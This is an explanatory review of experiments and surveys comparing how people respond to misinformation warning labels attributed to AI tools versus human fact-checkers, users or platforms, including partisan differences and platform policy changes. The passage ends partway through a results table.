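# How people respond to AI-generated veracity labels compared with human-written ones

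## What veracity labels are and how responses to them are measured

A veracity label is a notice on a social media post or headline that marks its claim as true, false or disputed. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Facebook, Twitter and other large platforms used algorithms to find suspect articles and engaged outside fact-checkers to verify them (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Most research concerns warnings, which mark content as false, misleading or disputed. TikTok's labels for AI-generated content (The News International, 2026, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*) indicate how a video was made rather than whether its claims are true, so they are not veracity labels.

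*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) separates veracity labels from context labels, which add background without a verdict, such as YouTube's notice that a government funds the outlet behind a video. Notes written by ordinary users can be either kind. In Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter), contributors write notes on posts, and X displays a note once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now runs a system modelled on it. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 of Meta's published notes from the month before the American midterm elections and found that many offered unneeded context or an opinion instead of a fact-check, so a count of notes overstates the number of veracity labels.

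A veracity label may come from a professional fact-checking organisation, a news outlet, a group of users, the platform itself or an AI fact-checker, meaning any automated system that issues a verdict on a claim, from a simple classifier to a large language model with web search. Often several of them share the work. When a fact-checker in Meta's programme rates a claim false, automated systems find copies of it and label those too. On X, AI accounts can draft notes, and human raters decide which ones readers see. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows notes by AI contributors and notes that AI and humans produced together.

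The terms "human label" and "AI label" are imprecise, so a comparison between them has to distinguish the source a label names, who or what wrote it, and whether it is correct.

Horne ran an attribution experiment, in which the warning stays the same, or nearly so, and only its named source changes. Horne randomly assigned 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter to five groups, and everyone scrolled through eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. In the other four, every false post carried a warning that named the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool as its source, depending on the group. Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org or Reuters had already checked every post, so all the warnings were correct, and human fact-checkers had reached the verdict even when the label credited AI. Differences between the four warning groups therefore measure how people respond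 to the named source, not how well AI systems check facts or how readers would respond to a note written by an AI system.

### Belief, trust, sharing and engagement

Researchers also differ in what they count as a response. Belief is how accurate a participant judges a claim to be. Trust is a looser term that can refer to trust in the information or in the fact-checkers. Horne asked people how far they trusted the information in each post, on a five-point scale. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, built a measure of trust in fact-checkers. Sharing intention is what participants say they would share, while engagement is the clicks, likes, replies and shares recorded from users on a live platform.

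These measures can give different results. In Horne's data, trust in a post and willingness to share it correlated at only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Horne also cites a 2021 report in which older people shared more misinformation than young people did but were less likely to believe it. A label can therefore change what people think of a post without much changing whether they share it, or the reverse.

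Asking people about one measure may also affect their answers on another. Glauser describes research by Hause Lin and colleagues, who ran advertisements on Facebook and Twitter that encouraged users to consider accuracy before sharing. Among users who had previously shared misinformation, such sharing fell by 2.6% on Facebook and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. Similarly, asking whether a post deserves trust just before asking about sharing may have some of the effect of a warning, even in the group that sees none. Horne asked both questions about every post, while Martel and Rand studied accuracy and sharing in separate experiments.

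Platform records are valuable because they show what people did rather than what they said they would do. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a post gave up when they saw a fact-checker's warning. In Spain the figure was 59%. These percentages don't measure the label's effect, however, because some of those people would have dropped the post anyway, and there is no comparison group that saw no warning.

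Share counts after a label appears are even harder to interpret. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that a "false" rating also reduced a post's reach under the American fact-checking programme that Meta has since closed, whereas a Community Note does not. Shares could therefore fall after a fact-check because readers heeded the warning or because the algorithm showed the post to fewer people.

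### Discernment

Lower belief in false posts is not enough to make a label useful. A label that made people doubt everything would achieve it. Researchers therefore often calculate discernment, the gap between responses to true and to false content:

discernment = average belief in true posts − average belief in false posts

The same subtraction works for sharing. Take some invented numbers, with belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

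| | Belief in true posts | Belief in false posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Label system A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Label system B | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Both systems lower belief in false posts by 10 points, but system A lowers belief in true posts by the same amount. System A therefore leaves people no better at telling true posts from false ones than they were without labels, while system B makes them better at it. A researcher who asked only about false posts would rate the two systems as equal.

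Mistaken labels can produce system A's result. The tainted truth effect is a fall in belief in accurate content after someone wrongly labels it false. How much harm it can do depends on how rare false posts are. Suppose 100 posts in a feed of 1,000 are false, and a checker correctly judges 90% of the false posts and 90% of the true ones. It will flag 90 false posts and 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of its warnings will be on accurate content even though 90% of its verdicts are right. The arithmetic is the same for a human checker, but an automated one can issue far more verdicts.

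The implied truth effect is a rise in belief in false posts that carry no label. Once readers know that a platform labels false content, they may assume that an unlabelled post has been checked and passed. In a hypothetical set of ten false posts, two carry warnings and lose 12 points of belief each, while the other eight gain 3 points each. The losses and gains both total 24 points, so average belief in the false posts doesn't change.

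Experiments can easily miss this effect. In Horne's study, every false post in the warning groups had a label and no true post did, so a participant who read the absence of a label as a sign of truth would have been right each time. Martel and Rand labelled most of the false posts, so participants could still be misled about the rest. In real feeds, many more false posts go unlabelled. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a Community Note, against 20.5% of those on X. AFP's choice of posts is not a random sample of falsehoods, and Meta's contributors may be annotating other claims. Even so, unlabelled false posts are common on both platforms. An AI system that could label many more posts might reduce the problem,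 or it might make each missing label more misleading because the labelling would seem complete.

### The baseline for human fact-checkers

Judging how well AI labels work requires a figure for human-written ones. The best available figure comes from Cameron Martel and David Rand, then both at MIT, who pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, all in the United States. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) describes the design. Participants were recruited in 2021 and 2022 through online services including Lucid, MTurk and Prolific. Each saw between 12 and 36 true and false headlines from a politically mixed pool. They were randomly assigned to see either no warnings or fact-checker warnings on most of the false headlines. Participants rated the headlines' accuracy in ten of the experiments and indicated whether they would share them in the other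 eleven.

Warnings on false headlines lowered belief in those headlines by 27.6% and the intention to share them by 24.6%. These percentages are relative to the control group's level, so if belief without a warning were 40 out of 100, a 27.6% fall would bring it to about 29.

Martel and Rand were mainly interested in people who distrust fact-checkers. In a preliminary survey of 1,000 people, they tested an eight-question measure of that trust and found that Republicans scored lower than Democrats. Republicans who knew more about news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills were the most distrustful, so ignorance does not explain their distrust well. The warnings still worked on distrustful participants, lowering their belief by 12.9% and their sharing intention by 16.7%. The effect held even in the least trusting quarter of the sample, and Rand saw "no evidence of any backfire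 effect", according to *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), a press text from MIT's business school.

Distrustful people showed less than half of the average reduction in belief but about two-thirds of the average reduction in sharing. This fits one explanation offered by Martel and Rand, that people avoid sharing content others can see is labeled false to protect their reputation, whatever they privately think of the label. The comparison doesn't prove that explanation, because the two figures come from different experiments.

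Their other explanations have different implications for AI labels. A warning may simply prompt people to look harder at a headline, in which case its source should matter little. Some Republicans may express distrust of fact-checkers because their leaders do, without feeling it deeply. Others may respect fact-checkers' skill but object to how they choose what to check. An AI system that answers whenever a user asks would avoid that objection, at least in part, though people could still suspect its makers of bias. People may also accept that a particular headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general.

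### Why an AI source could help or hurt

Few readers have time to verify a warning. According to Horne, they usually replace the hard question of whether a claim is true with the easier one of whether they trust whoever vouches for it. When a label is attributed to AI instead of fact-checkers, the easier question becomes whether readers trust AI, and psychologists have reasons to expect either more trust or less.

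Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's judgement even when it is at least as good as a person's. Horne, drawing on work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, links it to seeing a system make a mistake, since people forgive a human adviser for an error that would make them give up on a machine. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. Both can occur, since someone may start out impressed by a machine and stop trusting it after its first mistake. This matters when interpreting experiments in which every label is correct, because participants never see the real mistake that triggers the aversion, though they may think they have if a warning contradicts something they firmly believe.

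The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a particular machine by their stereotypes about machines in general. The positive stereotype is that machines are objective, consistent and politically neutral, while the negative one is that they lack human judgement and cannot understand context, irony or intent. Both can apply to fact-checking. People may think a machine is well suited to checking whether a quoted unemployment rate matches the official one, but that a person should decide whether an accurate figure is misleading in context. The positive stereotype should matter most among people who think human fact-checkers are biased, and the negative one when a claim requires interpretation. Because neither stereotype depends on how good the particular system is, simply describing a label as "AI" could raise or lower its credibility.

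### What the main platforms now do

The comparison now matters in practice because platforms are changing who checks their posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt Community Notes. It began testing the notes that March, and three weeks later made them public and closed its American fact-checking programme, according to *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), a Buenos Aires Times article from AFP, which is a partner in Meta's programme abroad. By September 2026 Meta had counted more than 50,000 notes in the United States, and by November it reported a rate of about 240 a day.

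Professional labels are still used in the European Union, where Meta says it attached fact-checking labels to 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025. Mündges compares this figure with the 50,000 American notes. The comparison overstates the difference, because the European total includes every copy that automated matching found, while each copy of a post needs its own Community Note. Meta told Mantzarlis that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the old American programme. Mündges knew of no public data on the scale of that programme, so the claim is hard to test.

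In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public cannot see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues. Meta hopes notes will eventually make fact-checking unnecessary but has given no date. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

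X users can ask Grok, the platform's own chatbot, about a claim. Grok's account began answering on X in March 2025, and a bot from the AI company Perplexity has also checked posts. AI systems now also write most of the published Community Notes. According to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, six AI accounts that X runs wrote 55% of the notes that raters found helpful in September 2026.

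## The same warning from different named sources: surveys and experiments

### What people say about AI as a fact-checker

When asked to compare fact-checking labels, Americans rate those from professional fact-checkers only slightly higher than those from algorithms. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, surveyed 1,003 adults online in March 2022, with a sample that roughly matched American internet users. Respondents saw an example of a label on a misleading post, then rated labels from four sources, in random order, on how effective each was and how much confidence they had in it. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, and the figures below average the two.

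| Source of the label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Independent fact-checkers | 4.24 |
| News organisations | 4.12 |
| Algorithms | 4.02 |
| Other social media users | 3.88 |

Fact-checkers' labels scored reliably higher than those of algorithms and users. The differences between news organisations and algorithms, and between algorithms and users, were small enough to be due to chance. All four averages were close to the middle of the scale. Fact-checkers' labels averaged 0.22 points higher than algorithms', about a sixth of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The source of the label accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, and respondents' party for about 6%.

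The paper's statistics imply that Jia and Lee treated each respondent's four ratings as if they came from four different people. Comparing each person's ratings with one another would probably have been a more sensitive test, so the survey is weak evidence that people see no difference between an algorithm's label and a news outlet's.

People who trusted the news media rated every kind of label higher. The link was about as strong for algorithmic labels (regression coefficient 0.25) as for fact-checkers' labels (0.24). If people who distrust journalists saw algorithms as a neutral alternative, the link should have been weaker or absent for algorithmic labels.

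The survey asked for a general opinion, and respondents may not be good at predicting how a warning would affect them. It also asked about "algorithms", eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Many respondents may have thought of the system that ranks their Facebook feed, which is very different from a language model that looks up evidence.

More recent surveys do ask about chatbots. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, first included them in its 2025 survey (*Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report*, 2025). GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that when respondents were asked where they would go to check a suspicious story, 38% named a news source they trusted, 25% named fact-checking websites and 9% named AI chatbots, the least popular choice. The chatbot figure is a poor measure of distrust because it partly reflects how few people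 used chatbots for news at the time.

People who use AI chatbots for news are more likely to trust news from them. In the institute's 2026 figures, summarised in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 44% of these users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else and 20% of people overall. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try one. Using chatbots to check whether a source is reliable was especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in places where few people trust the news, such as Hungary and Romania.

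Even chatbot users are cautious. Pew Research Center found that only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true there, and about half at least sometimes see chatbot news that they think is inaccurate. Many respondents in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) checked AI answers against other sources, especially on health or politics. In a 2026 Pew survey of Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% said doubts about accuracy were a major reason they don't, and another 30% said they were a minor reason.

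These surveys concern a tool that people choose to consult, whereas a warning appears without being requested, on a post they are already looking at, and takes a second to read. Someone who would never ask a chatbot about the news might still hesitate before sharing a post that an AI system has marked as false, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

### A clear lead for fact-checkers in 2020

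An early attribution experiment found a much larger advantage for fact-checkers than the later opinion survey did. According to NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020), Yaqub and colleagues showed about 1,500 US residents 12 headlines each, some true, some false and some satirical. Each false or satirical headline had a line of red text beneath it. Participants said whether they would share the article with friends, and why.

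| Named source | Text of the label | Fall in non-true headlines that people intended to share |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | "Multiple fact-checking journalists dispute the credibility of this news" | 43% |
| News media | "Major news outlets dispute the credibility of this news" | 25% |
| Public | "A majority of Americans disputes the credibility of this news" | 22% |
| AI | "Computer algorithms using AI dispute the credibility of this news" | 22% |

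The AI label was about half as effective as the fact-checkers' label, but it did as well as a label citing most of the American public and nearly as well as one citing major news outlets. People therefore seem to have favoured fact-checkers in particular rather than human judgement in general.

The labels also differ in how they describe the source, so the 21-point gap combines the effects of the source and its description. "Multiple fact-checking journalists" implies that several people with relevant training examined the story and agreed. "Computer algorithms using AI" doesn't indicate competence at this task, and "dispute" is an odd verb for software. The gap might have been smaller if the human label had credited one unnamed fact-checker, or if the AI label had credited several independent systems.

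Sharing is an imperfect measure of belief here, since the most common reason people gave for wanting to share a fake story was that it was funny. A warning does little to make a story less funny, and readers of satire may already know it isn't true. The 22% for the AI label is also an average across groups that reacted very differently. Republicans said they would share slightly more non-true headlines when AI disputed them.

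### Horne's 2023 experiment

Horne tested a similar set of sources in May 2023, and this time AI matched fact-checkers or did slightly better. The participants were 1,026 Facebook users and 1,023 Twitter users recruited through the survey service Prolific, and they were younger, more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. Warnings attributed to the platform or its users named the site the participant used. Horne chose 16 recent posts on any topic that fact-checkers had reviewed, and each participant saw a random eight of them.

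Horne converted every answer on the five-point trust and sharing scales to a number between −1 and +1, so one step on either scale is worth 0.5. Horne then used a multilevel regression to estimate the effect of each warning on false posts, accounting for each person having rated four of them. The regression also adjusted for age, education, political leaning, trust in news organisations and platforms, and scores on a short reasoning test.

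| Named source | Change in trust | Change in sharing intention |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.160 | −0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | −0.072 |
| Other users | −0.117 | −0.045 |
| The platform | −0.108 | −0.070 |

All four warnings clearly lowered trust in false posts compared with the group that saw no warnings. The AI warning moved the average answer by about a third of a step and the fact-checkers' warning by about a quarter. The difference between those two effects, 0.033, is equivalent to one answer in fifteen moving by a single step.

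Horne's abstract describes AI warnings as "modestly more effective", but the evidence for even a modest advantage is thin. With five groups there are ten possible pairs to compare. When two groups really respond alike, a test at the usual 5% threshold still has a one in twenty chance of finding a difference. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 40%. Horne therefore applied the Šidák correction, which raises each p-value according to the number of tests. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none.) For m tests, the formula is:

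corrected p = 1 − (1 − p)^m

After correction for ten tests, no warning source differed reliably from any other. The p-value for AI against the platform rose from 0.010 to 0.096, above the 0.05 threshold, and the p-value for AI against other users rose from 0.043 to 0.356. AI against fact-checkers, the comparison that bears most directly on human and AI labels, was not significant even before correction, and its p-value rose from 0.170 to 0.845. Four of the ten pairs compare a warning with no warning and could arguably be excluded. Correcting only for the six pairs of warnings gives about 0.059 for AI against the platform, still just above the threshold.

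The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and fact-checkers runs from 0.01 in favor of fact-checkers to 0.06 in favor of AI, so the two sources may still differ. An AI label could be better by about an eighth of a step on the trust scale and is unlikely to be much worse.

For sharing, the regression doesn't support the abstract's claim that AI was again the most effective source. Fact-checkers had the largest coefficient, followed closely by the platform and AI. Warnings from other users had no reliable effect, and no two sources differed reliably from each other.

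The effects on sharing look tiny partly because few people wanted to share the posts in the first place. Over four false posts, the control group averaged −3.26 on a scale with a minimum of −4, so the score could fall by at most 0.74 points, or about 0.185 per post. Warnings from AI, fact-checkers and the platform each lowered the intention to share by a little under 40% of that maximum, and warnings from other users lowered it by about 24%.

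About 90% of people in the warning groups recalled seeing warnings, but on average they correctly named only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. The AI source seems to have stood out. When people in that group explained their ratings, their most common two-word phrase was "the AI" (418 times), while people in the other groups tended to write generic phrases such as "the warning". Some comments were approving, such as "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media". But the AI may have attracted comment because it was unfamiliar, and an effect that depends on novelty would fade as AI labels became common.

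### Readers who distrust the news

The stronger evidence for an AI advantage comes from the participants in Horne's sample who had low trust in news organisations. Before the experiment, participants answered three questions about the ability, good intentions and integrity of news organisations, which produced a score from −6 to +6. The median was −1, so at least half the participants were in the "low trust" group, with scores below zero.

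Among people with low trust in the news, the AI warning had an effect size of 0.471, against 0.213 for the warning from fact-checkers and 0.198 for the one from other users. The platform's warning had no reliable effect. The AI warning had a larger effect than each of the other three (p < 0.01 for each comparison). An effect size here is the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.471 means that a randomly chosen person who saw AI warnings would trust the false posts less than a randomly chosen person who saw none about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For fact-checkers' warnings the figure is about 56%. Among people with higher trust in the news, all four warnings worked and AI had no advantage.

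The regression coefficients suggest that distrustful readers do not find AI especially persuasive. They imply the following changes in total trust across the four false posts, on a scale from −4 to +4, for people at three levels of trust in the news.

| Named source | News trust −3 | News trust 0 | News trust +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.31 | −0.56 | −0.82 |
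| Other users | −0.27 | −0.50 | −0.72 |
| The platform | −0.18 | −0.51 | −0.84 |

The AI warning is about equally effective at every level of trust in the news. The other three become much less effective as trust falls, which leaves AI the most effective among the least trusting participants. Among the most trusting, AI has the smallest effect of the four. These figures assume that effects change linearly with trust, and relatively few participants scored as high as +3, so the right-hand column is the least certain. Horne's direct comparison of the more trusting participants found no advantage for AI but did not show it to be worse.

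Horne suggests that people who distrust news organisations see AI as a neutral party, whereas the other sources all involve humans. Participants' comments support this. So does the related finding that people who distrusted social media platforms responded somewhat more to AI than to the other warnings, while people who trusted the platforms did not. However, Horne examined several traits and two outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely than in a single planned comparison. The finding needs to be replicated in an experiment designed to test it.

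It is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 survey, in which trust in the news predicted people's opinion of algorithmic labels just as well as their opinion of fact-checkers' labels. Perhaps respondents in the two surveys had different kinds of software in mind. In Horne's data, trust in the news mattered most for warnings from the platform. If Jia and Lee's respondents took "algorithms" to mean Facebook's or Twitter's own software, their answers would reflect their view of those companies. People who see a label attributed to "an AI tool" might instead imagine software independent of the platforms.

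### Experiments in which the source made little difference

Other experiments suggest that the named source matters less than the 2020 result or Horne's low-trust group would imply. The largest is by Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. In three online experiments with 3,978 participants, they presented fact-checks as either human-made or AI-assisted. The AI was described as either writing the whole fact-check or automatically finding an existing human one. Reading a fact-check still made people better at telling true from false when they knew AI was involved.

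This evidence is useful because Chae and Tewksbury measured discernment, not just belief in false claims, and because they included a mixed arrangement in which a machine delivers a person's work, as happens with much of the labelling on large platforms. But they tested whole fact-checks, which give readers several sentences of evidence. Those readers have less need to rely on who wrote the check than readers of a brief flag, who have little to judge it by except its source.

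The source of a brief indicator can also matter little. *More Than Just Warnings* (2025) describes an online experiment with 537 people that varied the source of a credibility rating and how finely it graded the content. The source barely affected participants' opinions of the posts or their view of the system, but it affected how informative they found the rating. Finer grades helped people form more nuanced opinions.

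Readers may overlook the source of a correction. *Source Matters?* (Wang and Feldman, 2025) reports a February 2022 survey experiment on Twitter corrections in which most respondents paid little attention to source information. Naming Twitter itself as the source did make the correction less persuasive, which fits the weak performance of platform warnings among Horne's distrustful participants. If inattention is common, the size of a source effect will depend heavily on the label's design. A label that puts "AI" in its first words will produce a larger effect than one that mentions it in small print, whatever people think of AI.

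Horne also cites a 2022 experiment by Jia and others in which labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts equally among liberal participants. Jia later co-wrote the opinion survey, where fact-checkers had a small lead. The samples and questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but a preference people express in a survey does not necessarily show up when they judge a post.

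AI labels can also come from different sources. Chua and Han (2026) argue in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* that earlier researchers tended to treat AI fact-checkers as interchangeable. They cite *Checking the Fact-Checkers* (2023), in which Liu, Qi, Wang and Metzger studied how the type of source, its perceived credibility and differences between readers affect fact-checking. Chua and Han asked 139 people in Singapore to rate health stories. They then showed each person one of the false stories again, marked as fake by either a "U.S.-based AI model" or a "China-based AI model".

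The story's average credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a five-point scale, and the size of the fall depended on the model's country. How credible participants thought the AI fact-checker was accounted for about half of that difference. The overall fall is hard to interpret because participants rated the same story twice, with a red warning added the second time, and could easily guess what the researchers expected. The study also had no group that saw a human label. The difference between the two countries is more informative, since both groups went through the same procedure. A label naming Grok, ChatGPT or DeepSeek could therefore get a different response from one that credits only "AI", because readers have opinions about the companies and countries behind these models.

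### Why the 2020 and 2023 results differ

In the 2020 study, the fact-checkers' label was about twice as effective as the AI label. In the 2023 study, the two were about equally effective. The studies differ in what they measured, how they worded the labels, when they took place and who took part, and any of these could explain the different results.

Horne suggests that the results conflict because Yaqub and colleagues measured only sharing. This explains some of the conflict, since AI's apparent first place in 2023 was in trust, but not all of it. On sharing, Horne's AI and fact-checker warnings had almost identical effects, each lowering the intention to share by a little under 40% of the maximum possible reduction. Yaqub's team counted the headlines people meant to share, while Horne measured intention on a scale, but a twofold difference should be visible on either measure.

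Part of the disagreement could be noise. So few of Horne's participants wanted to share false posts that the experiment measured differences in sharing imprecisely. Its confidence interval includes a fact-checker advantage over AI of roughly 20 percentage points, close to the 21 points Yaqub found on the same relative measure. The sharing results from 2023 therefore don't firmly contradict those from 2020, though they show no sign of the earlier gap. Horne also asked about trust immediately before asking about sharing, which may have made everyone more cautious and shrunk any gap further.

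The wording of the labels probably contributed as well. Yaqub's fact-checker label had the advantage of mentioning "multiple" journalists, while the AI label in the same study referred to "computer algorithms". Horne's label credited an AI tool, a plainer description that suggests a product made for the job.

The dates of the studies may also matter. In early 2020 most people had little direct experience of a machine that could discuss a news story, but by May 2023 ChatGPT had been public for six months. Of the three American results, the one from 2020 found a wide gap between fact-checkers and machines, the opinion survey of March 2022 found a narrow one, and Horne detected none in 2023. Each result comes from a different measure, so together they don't establish a trend, and any change may not continue in the same direction. Horne expects that people could come to trust AI more as it improves,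 or less as they see it make mistakes, and there has been far more opportunity for both since 2023.

The make-up of the samples is a weaker explanation. Horne's participants leaned liberal, which should favour AI, because in 2020 Democrats responded to the AI label much more than Republicans did. But those Democrats still responded more to fact-checkers (a 61% fall) than to AI (a 40% fall), so fact-checkers would have been well ahead even in a sample made up entirely of Democrats.

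The most plausible remaining explanations are the wording of the labels, the date, and the imprecision of the 2023 sharing data. An experiment could separate the effects of wording and date by showing current users both sets of labels. If the 2020 wording still gave fact-checkers a large lead and the 2023 wording did not, the wording would be responsible. If neither did, attitudes to AI have probably changed.

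### The missing test on true posts

Both experiments put warnings only on content that deserved them, so they could not show the harm a more persuasive source can do. In real use, some warnings are wrong, and those from a source that readers follow more readily will do more damage. Horne makes this point about AI warnings, arguing that they should be highly accurate because they can change behaviour.

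A hypothetical calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Take the effect sizes for people who distrust the news, 0.471 for AI and 0.213 for fact-checkers, and suppose that a mistaken warning lowers trust in a true post by as much as a correct one lowers trust in a false post. Suppose also that 95% of the fact-checkers' warnings are correct but only 70% of the AI system's. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives:

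fact-checkers: 0.95 × 0.213 − 0.05 × 0.213 ≈ 0.19

AI: 0.70 × 0.471 − 0.30 × 0.471 ≈ 0.19

The two sources have equal totals, even though the AI system is wrong six times as often. But per warning issued, the AI system does about 13 times as much harm to trust in true posts, and most of that harm falls on publishers and users who said nothing false. An experiment that labels only false posts would show the AI system to be more than twice as effective and would not measure this harm.

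## Whether an AI source weakens partisan resistance to fact-checks

Averages across all readers can hide a difference between people who like a fact-check's conclusion and people who don't. Several research teams expect an AI source to help most with people who dislike the conclusion, because many people believe that fact-checkers take sides. *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy* (Jia, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers favour one side. The teams reason that people who believe this can dismiss an unwelcome verdict as biased without considering the evidence, but can't do so as easily if the verdict comes from a machine they think is non-partisan.

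This prediction relies on the positive stereotype of machines, but the negative one may matter too. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 291 American adults and found that trust in a fact-checker depended on how strongly its interface triggered each stereotype.

### How to test the hypothesis

Partisan resistance is a form of motivated reasoning, which means judging a message by whether it suits one's side instead of by its evidence. To measure it, researchers need fact-checks that please some participants and annoy others. One method is to show a false story that attacks a party and then correct it. Democrats should welcome a correction that clears Democrats of a false accusation and dislike one that clears Republicans, and Republicans should do the opposite. If the evidence is equally good in both cases, a difference in how people rate the corrections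 suggests bias:

partisan gap = average rating of welcome fact-checks − average rating of unwelcome fact-checks

Researchers also vary the named source. If an AI source weakens partisan resistance, the gap between parties should be smaller when a fact-check is attributed to AI than when it is attributed to people. Comparing AI and human labels among Republicans alone would not test this, because a label that worked better with Republicans might work better with everyone.

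A smaller gap is not always an improvement, as some invented credibility ratings on a seven-point scale show.

| Named source | Welcome fact-checks | Unwelcome fact-checks | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| AI system A | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| AI system B | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Systems A and B reduce the gap in credibility between welcome and unwelcome fact-checks by the same amount. System A does this by making unwelcome fact-checks more credible, while System B only makes welcome ones less credible and has no effect on the people who resist.

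### How partisans rate the fact-check

Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) tested whether an AI source weakens partisan resistance to fact-checks. Their 645 American participants read a social media post with misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction attributed to human experts, AI, crowdsourcing, or human experts working with AI. Participants rated corrections that cleared the other party as less credible. Attributing the correction to AI or crowdsourcing significantly reduced this bias, but it remained evident when the correction was attributed to human experts, with or without AI.

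The crowdsourcing label succeeded even though a crowd consists of people with political opinions, which suggests that the stereotype of machines as objective does not fully explain the results. Participants may have assumed that the biases of many people cancel out, or they may have objected to experts in particular.

The result for the combined label matters because fact-checking often combines human and automated work, as in Meta's programme. If mentioning experts is enough to bring back partisan bias, a platform that accurately described this combination might lose the advantage of naming AI. However, the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the experiment reports less motivated reasoning for partly AI-generated messages too, which conflicts with Chung and colleagues' result for the combined label.

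According to the same summary, people trusted human experts most overall but disregarded them when they disliked the message. If experts had both a higher average rating and a wider gap, their welcome corrections must have scored higher than AI's, which implies that AI made welcome corrections less credible. At least part of AI's smaller gap therefore comes from lower trust in welcome corrections, as with system B in the invented example. The AI label may also have made unwelcome corrections more credible, but we can't tell from the averages alone.

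The same three researchers found a similar pattern for health information in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023), which compared fact-checks credited to human experts, AI and a consensus of users. Partisan bias in credibility ratings was lower with the AI and user-consensus labels than with the expert label.

*Fact-checking in the age of AI* (Moon and Kahlor, 2025) extended the work to other scientific topics. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 in which a politician accused the opposing party of misconduct, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. They then read a fact-check that gave evidence against the post and cited either human scientists or AI. Partisan bias was smaller when the fact-check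 cited AI. Participants were more likely to rate the AI fact-check as objective, balanced and trustworthy, even when it cleared the party they opposed. They also had less trust in posts that benefited their own party once an AI fact-check had refuted them.

Moon and Kahlor suggest that people see AI as both objective and flawed, and that this combination makes them stop and question what they are reading instead of asking whether it feels true to their side. If so, the benefit depends partly on AI seeming fallible and could shrink if people came to accept AI verdicts without much thought.

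These three experiments are the best support for the hypothesis, but they are not fully independent, because Won-Ki Moon worked on all of them. They also rely mainly on ratings of the fact-check. Someone can call a fact-check biased and still believe the false story less after reading it, so ratings may make partisans seem more resistant than they are.

### How much partisans believe the false post

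Jia and colleagues measured belief in the posts themselves, and their results are less favourable to the hypothesis. They built a website that looked like Twitter and began collecting data in March 2021. Each participant saw six true and six false posts about COVID-19. They chose posts they considered politically neutral and attributed them to invented candidates for Congress, whose profiles identified them as liberal or conservative. The same false claim could therefore come from a participant's own side or the other side.

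The false posts carried either no label or a notice that their accuracy was "disputed" by a misinformation detection algorithm, by other users or by third-party fact-checkers. Each participant was in one of eight groups, which combined the four label conditions with two kinds of candidate. The analysis covered 1,677 liberals and conservatives and excluded 353 moderates. It also excluded 151 people who couldn't recall the label, so the labels may look more effective than they would be among inattentive users.

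The table gives the fall in perceived accuracy of the false posts compared with the unlabelled group, on a seven-point scale.

| Participants and posts | Algorithm | Fact-checkers | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, posts by liberals | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives, posts by conservatives | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Liberals, posts by conservatives | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
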